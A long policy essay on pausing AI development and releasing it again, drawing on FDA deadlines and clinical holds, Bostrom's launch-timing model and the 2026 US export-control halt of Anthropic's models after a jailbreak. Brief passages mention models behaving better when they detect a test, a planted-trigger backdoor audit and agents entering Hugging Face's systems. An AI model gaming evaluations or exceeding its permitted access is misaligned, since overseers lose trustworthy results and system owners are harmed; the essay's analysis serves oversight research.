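The political scientist Daniel Carpenter suspected that officials facing a deadline would approve some drugs before they had learned enough about them. In 2008 he and two colleagues studied approvals going back to 1950. After the 1992 law, decisions bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more than five times as likely as others to leave the market for safety reasons, and more than four times as likely to need the FDA's most serious warning label, according to HealthDay's *Drugs Approved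 Under Deadline More Likely to Run Into Trouble Later*. The Harvard Gazette (2008) quotes Carpenter as saying withdrawals were only two to three times as likely. Companies withdraw few drugs, so any estimate of this difference is uncertain.

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that of 21 drugs withdrawn or given the most serious warning since 1993, the FDA had approved 14 within two months of a deadline. This widely reported count doesn't by itself show that deadlines cause errors, because if 60% of all approvals came in those months, chance alone would produce about 13. Carpenter's comparison of rates avoids this problem, but reviewers may take longest over the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs might have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could say of any single drug that two more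 months would have made the difference.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines. In a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*, the economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the analysis of drug safety. The auditors' 2002 report also suggests that any overall harm was modest. Companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, about 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and about 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000.

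The deadlines probably led the FDA to err less by delaying drugs and more by approving them hastily, but patients probably gained more from the faster reviews than they lost. Carpenter thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on hiring staff, which could shorten reviews without forcing officials to decide before they are ready.

### The clinical hold

The FDA also has a smaller procedure for pausing and permitting drugs that companies are still testing. A company must send the FDA its plan before giving a new drug to people. The trial may begin after 30 days without explicit approval, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also impose a hold after a trial has started. Researchers then can't enrol anyone else, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug.

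Under federal rules, the FDA can put an early trial on hold for reasons that include an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury, unqualified researchers, and too little information to judge the danger. It can put a later trial on hold for the same reasons, or because the trial is too badly designed to answer the question it was meant to test. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

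The company then fixes the problems and sends a complete reply, which the FDA must answer within another 30 days. The trial stays stopped until the FDA agrees to let it proceed. The FDA can therefore keep a dangerous trial on hold for as long as necessary, but it can't leave a company waiting without telling it what is wrong. The American suspension of risky virus research gave researchers no such protection.

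FDA staff who studied new applications from 2013 found that the agency's drug centre put about 9% of them on hold. It is harder to learn how many holds end and how quickly, because the FDA generally may not reveal that an application exists unless the company has already done so. Holds that companies have announced vary widely in length. In September 2020, AstraZeneca stopped its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a volunteer fell ill. British regulators let the British trial resume within a week, while the FDA kept the American one on hold until October 23. In 2014, the FDA lifted a hold on Geron's blood-cancer drug imetelstat after about eight months, and it approved the drug ten years later.

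The FDA can also lift a hold too soon. In July 2016 it stopped a trial of a leukaemia treatment made by Juno Therapeutics after three patients died of brain swelling. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug that patients took beforehand and proposed to drop it. The explanation was plausible but untested, and the FDA lifted the hold within a week. Two more patients died of brain swelling that November, and Juno abandoned the treatment.

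### An FDA for AI

Several people have proposed licensing AI in a similar way. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and members of Congress have since proposed AI agencies. *Pause For Thought* describes policy researcher David Manheim's more detailed plan. His regulator would quickly approve small models and minor new uses of existing ones, but examine each new frontier model for dangerous abilities, for instance by asking it to hack into computers or spread copies of itself. Governments would pause frontier models only until the regulator was ready.

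*Pause For Thought* argues that regulators predictably err by blocking many good things along with the bad. Someone who fears that AI could destroy humanity might gladly accept an overcautious regulator. But the FDA became faster once Congress let it collect fees and gave it deadlines, and an AI regulator could come under the same pressure, so neither its supporters nor its opponents can assume that it would stay overcautious.

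The comparison with drugs is imperfect because AI models keep changing after release. The FDA approves a particular compound at stated doses and for stated uses, and a patient years later takes the same compound that researchers tested. AI companies change their models often, and customers connect them to new tools and data. A regulator that required a new licence for every change would soon have a backlog, but if it never required one, the licence would cover a model that nobody had tested. Since 2022, US law has let medical device makers get advance approval for planned changes. The same approach could work for AI if developers could predict what each change would do.

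AI also has no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. A cancer trial can measure how long patients live, and luck tends to average out over a thousand patients because each responds separately. A thousand test questions put to one AI model don't offer the same protection, because a single hidden flaw could affect every copy at once. Some AI models might also detect a test and behave better during it, which drugs can't do. Without a trusted test, a regulator might leave much of the checking to the companies, as the aviation regulator did with Boeing.

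The formula for drug trials could also set the pass mark for a trusted test of AI models. Suppose that approving a dangerous model would do a thousand times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, and that the test could separate the two as well as the prostate cancer trial separates useless drugs from good ones. The pass mark would rise to about 3.8. A dangerous model would pass about once in 12,000 attempts, and more than a quarter of safe models would fail. A regulator could debate whether that was an acceptable trade-off. But no existing test of AI models provides the average scores a regulator would need to set the pass mark.

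Finally, the FDA's main decision comes just before a drug goes on sale. Until then, the drug can harm only the people in its trials and perhaps a few laboratory workers. A decision that late would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so the clinical hold may be a better model for AI than drug approval. A developer would submit its plan in advance, and the regulator could stop the work at any point. The regulator would then explain why in writing and answer a proposed remedy by a fixed date. For AI, though, the rule that lets work start if the regulator has not answered within 30 days would probably have to change.

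## What is learned during a pause and how long it should last

Hanson expects people to learn little from a pause because he thinks they learn about AI mainly by using it. Supporters of a pause say that safety research has fallen behind and would catch up if companies stopped building stronger models for a while. Some people who build the models agree that safety research is behind. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

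If Hanson is right, researchers will publish plenty of papers during a pause but get no better at predicting how a new model will behave, and the first models after the pause will fail in ways nobody had looked for. Supporters of a pause expect researchers to find hidden faults more often, and they expect methods that work on one model to work on the next.

Both could be partly right. Under most proposals, people would keep using existing models and learning from them, so Hanson's objection applies mainly to models nobody has built yet. Researchers can also gain experience with a technology without releasing it for general use, as biologists did in the 1970s when they tested a cloned virus in a sealed laboratory.

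### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long to wait before launching superintelligence by asking which date would give people alive today the longest lives. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view because it counts only people who already exist. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient with an otherwise fatal disease.

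In the simplest case, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

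The 97% is the break-even point between launching now and never launching. Waiting for a safer launch may be much better than either, so the figure doesn't imply that anyone should take such a risk. The calculation also treats a small chance of an enormously long life as equal to the certainty of an ordinary one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that calling 97% "acceptable" would risk being "highly misleading". The paper invites that misreading, though, by heading its table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

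Bostrom next allows the launch to wait. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, but in the meantime one person in 40 dies each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile when another year of deaths would cost more expected life than another year of research would save. In Bostrom's equations, that happens when the risk has fallen to

risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

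Here *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which to launch |
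|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate speed, and mostly when the starting risk is high. Waiting gains little if research is very slow, and it need not last long if research is very fast. The delays in the table follow from Bostrom's formula, but a commenter found a misprint elsewhere in the paper, which gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress when the formula gives 31.4.

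The model's death rate overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive now will die decades from now. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, using the actual death rate in the same formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to 6 or 7%. Someone who started at 20% would then wait about ten years instead of eight months.

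The best delay also depends on how people value future years. With a 50% risk and 1% progress, launching immediately is best. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If, in addition, people value extra years less the more of them they have, the best delay rises to 4.4 years.

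### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

Bostrom expects a burst of discoveries in safety research once somebody can build superintelligence, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will still apply. Afterwards, they can examine the real system in confinement and use it to speed up their own work.

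In one of his scenarios, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. A starting risk of 50% falls to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, but only to 20% over the following five, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 80% or more, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

This also gives people a reason to hurry before the pause. Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk is 20%, and research removes 10% of it a year until then. If people could skip those five years, the best choice under the model would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years, because research on the finished system is much more productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He agrees with Hanson that people learn most from the real system, but thinks they can learn a lot before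 releasing it. His rates of progress are illustrative, and the case for a short, late pause would be much weaker without the early burst of progress.

The version of the model closest to Hanson's committee includes safety tests and assumes that nobody knows the starting risk. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. The decision-makers launch after enough good results and otherwise keep working. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, which the whaling commission was unwilling to do.

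A badly run pause could be worse than none, and Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could push the work into the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight. Research might also move to less careful companies or countries, while regulators at home imposed paperwork that did not reduce the risk. Bostrom's list also includes the overhang.

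The danger that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A company that uses its lead to take extra precautions can pause only until a rival catches up. A worldwide prohibition has no such limit. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides "not today". The people in charge at any given time might also be neither very old nor very sick, and personally prefer to wait.

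Under the model, the remaining pause gets shorter with each year of research, because the research brings the risk closer to the level at which launching is best. A commenter had suspected that the answer would instead be three more years every time the model was run.

### Future people and consent

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who are not yet born, although extinction would prevent them from ever living. One commenter reran the simple model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the ideal delay grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The delay grew this much because the exact launch date has little effect on the life expectancy of people alive now. Waiting the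 original eight months adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

Bostrom replied to critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out each part separately. His earlier papers took the other side, and one showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but policymakers need both parts, and Bostrom postponed the analysis that includes future generations.

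Another commenter pointed out that the simple model can't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed, and that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

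In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. When a commenter made a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. That is true, but the patient risks only their own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's.

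People who die during a pause have not consented to the delay. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. A worldwide vote would at least let them state their preference, but the losing side would still face a danger or a delay it had voted against.

### Pausing early or late

Bostrom's plan requires people to stop AI development just when the reward for continuing is greatest. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, expects AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people to be so valuable that the industry would lobby fiercely against a pause. Such AI would also speed up research, probably helping capabilities more than safety because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Inspectors would struggle to find secret projects if one person in a garage could do work that once took a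 team of experts.

Dickens acknowledges that job losses might make the public angry enough to outweigh the industry's influence. He also thinks governments may take so long to agree on a pause that even an attempt to pause AI immediately would pause it at about human level.

Some supporters of an early pause think practice would make a later pause easier. Sceptics reply that COVID-19 restrictions may have left people less willing to accept such measures again. An early AI pause could have either effect, depending largely on whether people thought it had been worthwhile.

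In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the choice between early and late research. He separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using current ones. A pause on development removes only the first danger. Late research may be more productive, but it cannot prevent harm that occurs before it begins.

In Gan's main example, a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development schedule. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after a full year's delay it can follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. In one version, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

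These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Gan assumes that a laboratory using all its computing power for safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months. To keep the monthly risk under about 1%, it would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take about 17 months. It has 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the laboratory can't stay within the limits on both risk and delay.

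The one-year delay comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Bostrom's typical pause of 1.3 years is longer, so a leader could not complete it alone without losing its lead. A late pause would therefore probably need an agreement with rivals, as an early one would.

### Slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each industry that adopts it might be unable to go back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. In the model, an industry should adopt the technology once the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that disaster strikes now, multiplied by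 the chance of being unable to go back and by the size of the loss.

Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is disastrous and, if it is, a 10% chance each year that this becomes apparent. After ten years with no sign of disaster, the chance that it is disastrous has fallen to about 26%. The safest industries should therefore adopt the technology early and the most dangerous ones late.

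Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if a disaster would be very damaging, faster improvement in a technology eventually becomes a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up relatively little if most of the benefits lie in the future.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, society learns about the technology's dangers at the same speed however many industries use it. The benefit of slow adoption therefore does not come from a few early users revealing the dangers to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. That is plausible for fraud or disinformation, but less so for problems that appear only once a whole economy depends on AI. Hanson would reject the assumption. If people learned only from use, slower adoption would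 mean slower learning, and the case for slow adoption would be weaker.

The model is also about a different danger from Bostrom's. Keeping AI out of hospitals and schools would limit the harm it could do there, but would offer little protection from a superintelligence that could kill everyone as soon as one company launched it. For the harms the model covers, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk of disaster was low enough. This would be a pause with a release condition for each industry.

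When a regulator doesn't know whether people will learn from use, from research or simply from the passage of time, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments, because this policy gives the best result in the worst case. It resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a product on a small scale under supervision. It would allow some of the experience Hanson thinks people need while limiting the danger that concerns supporters of a pause.

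### How to tell whether a pause is producing knowledge

Bostrom and Gan both need to know how quickly research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a September 2026 Anthropic document on measuring the pace of AI development inside laboratories. During a pause, the committee would also need to know the pace of safety research. Counting papers or hours of computing wouldn't be enough, because both could grow while the danger stayed the same.

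Planted flaws would provide a better measure. One team could train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A second team would then search the model for flaws without being told about this one. If researchers were learning during the pause, the second team would miss fewer flaws each year without raising more false alarms.

Researchers also need to know whether their methods will work on stronger models, since Gan's results depend heavily on this. They could develop a method on older models and then try it on the newest ones available. The most direct test of Hanson's view would be to permit one confined training run slightly above the limit. Researchers would first predict in writing how the model would behave. If their predictions were no better than those from before the pause, Hanson would have a strong case.

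Somebody independent should run these tests. Companies that want the pause to end have reason to exaggerate progress, and researchers whose funding depends on the pause may have reason to play it down.

Even a clear result from a pause would not settle whether to end it. In Bostrom's simplest model, slow progress is often a reason to launch sooner, because waiting gains little. Someone who cares about future generations might conclude from the same slow progress that the pause should continue with a different research programme.

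Slow progress would also be hard to detect. Suppose the searchers miss 50 of 100 planted flaws at the start of a pause and are tested again a year later. If they have improved by 50%, they will miss about 25, which is too large a change to be luck. If they have improved by 10%, they will miss about 45, and chance could easily explain the difference. To detect a 10% improvement reliably after one year, the testers would need more than 1,500 planted flaws in each round.

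## Government powers to stop and release AI models

No government has paused AI long enough to learn much from the pause. The closest attempt, the American halt of the frontier models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, lasted 18 days. It is still useful for testing Hanson's claim because officials stopped the models and then let them return.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software.

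Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem during a call with the White House about something else, and officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Jassy said he was worried about other companies' models too.

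Security officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

At 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m., the company had cut off everyone's access.

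Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that foreign military-intelligence services might obtain.

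The letter restricted only foreigners, but export law defines exports broadly. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The restriction therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own Canadian engineers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and each mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so it could comply immediately only by shutting out Americans as well.

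Anthropic could apply for licences, but the restriction had no end date. It would stay in force until the Commerce Department sent another letter, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's stated reason in the letter was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not describe the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said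 the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* quotes Sacks as saying the government then acted "reluctantly". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official accusing the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

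Anthropic objected that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a standard that allowed a recall over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

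Anthropic seems to have been right about the jailbreak itself, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary. In one case Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic repeated the test with other models, all of them could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the controls to end.

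But these tests do not resolve officials' reasonable worry that even a harmless breach could be a sign that a harmful one was possible, since only safeguards separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5. Testers, including some working for the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on those safeguards before the launch, and Amazon got past one within days. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks, and that it had several other layers of defence.

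### The release

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If they had kept to that condition, the pause might never have ended because, as Barnett argued in 2023, a company can't meet a standard of proof that no known method can satisfy.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria the department would use to restore access, how long it would take and "who in the administration decides" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted an answer by June 26.

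That day Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, and to both their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline because the department had not yet cleared it for the general public.

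On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new classifier to screen requests for the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and an older model handles the blocked requests. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

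Lutnick's final letter also lists three promises from Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks a promise or "should circumstances change". The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, share information about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

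### Who ended the halt

The June halt had a named decision-maker, Lutnick, who signed all three letters and cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. The government published no test for lifting the controls. Sacks had said they should end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and officials privately told the company they would lift them once it had addressed their security concerns. This release condition is vague, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic met it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear why the department had changed its position.

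The new classifier can explain only part of the decision. It made Fable 5 harder to misuse, but four days earlier the department had released Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials could justify that release because they chose who received the model. They then withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 entirely, and after that they relied mainly on Anthropic's promise to keep consulting them about who got access.

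There is good evidence of bargaining. Anthropic's promises about future models went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Amodei, whom the administration disliked, stayed in the background while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. In September, Lutnick explained why he now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The remark, in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), seems to describe a settled quarrel more than a safety review. But regulators often extract promises before they let a company resume, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing, so bargaining doesn't rule out a real judgement about risk.

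Competition from rival models probably did not end the halt. Weaker models could already do what the Amazon report described, which weakened the case for controls from the first day, yet the controls lasted more than two weeks. Chinese companies were getting closer to a model like Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. But at the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers in late June at the administration's request, so officials were evidently willing to hold back all the leading American models for a few weeks.

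Allies and customers also applied pressure. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on certain models, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23. No court compelled the government to act in the week that followed, and nobody has shown that any of this pressure changed when the restrictions were lifted.

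On June 30 the Commerce Department still had the power it claimed to continue the pause, and it stated a finding about the models. It is unclear whether the pause would have ended then without pressure. The halt is therefore a mixed case, though closer to a pause that the authorised body lifted than to one that outsiders ended. It does little to weaken Hanson's claim, because Lutnick judged whether two products were safe enough to sell, and nobody had to decide whether more capable AI would be good for the world.

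### Whether the halt was legal

For the first time, Commerce treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights (the numbers that training produces) or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated a conversation with the model as a "release" of that technology, although it had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers but never see the weights.

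The government could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the replies. According to *Harvard Law Review*, this would probably not be enough. Engineers can also recover source code from a finished program with a great deal of work, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

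Other laws have gaps too. The president's emergency economic powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the president from using them against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. Its supporters evidently think the department needs new authority, which weakens the argument that it already had this power in June.

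Even a legally weak order can work if a company obeys it first and argues later. A large company has more to lose from criminal charges or a long fight with the government than from two weeks offline. Anthropic has fought the government in court over a different order, the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. That order lasted for months before a federal judge struck it down in August on constitutional grounds.

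### Voluntary tests and the September accord

Ten days before the June halt, Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

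An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump cancelled the signing of a stricter version in May because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness. Sacks then pushed for the shorter period and for a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. The clause limits only what officials can do under this section, so Lutnick was still able to use export law ten days later.

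After June, companies had reason to doubt that the tests were voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the controls amounted to a licensing system. The arrangement may give officials more freedom than a licensing law would, because they can threaten to stop a model without having to publish a standard or meet a deadline.

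The 60 days ended on August 1, but the government has not published the agencies' framework, so companies and courts can't check whether officials apply it consistently. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers. The government could still publish the procedure, including who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it might not apply to a model that is mainly dangerous in biology or that its developer can't control.

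On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

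The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in this way in July.

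Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't specify what happens to a model that fails an audit. An auditor's report could give a permitting body much of the evidence it would need, but the accord doesn't create one, and a company could still release a model despite a damning report.

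### The two Sanders bills

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two laws that would go much further, and their pauses would end in different ways. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review system in place.

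Only the temporary pause has a release condition. The pause would end once the department could review advanced AI, even if researchers had learned nothing about making it safe. The department would then have to judge individual systems, much as the Food and Drug Administration judges drugs.

Governments can be slow to meet the conditions for ending a pause, as the long suspension of American virus research shows. A new department would need a budget, a Senate-confirmed head and hundreds of specialists whom AI companies would also want to hire. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by keeping the department short of money, but the industry would have an unusually strong reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator.

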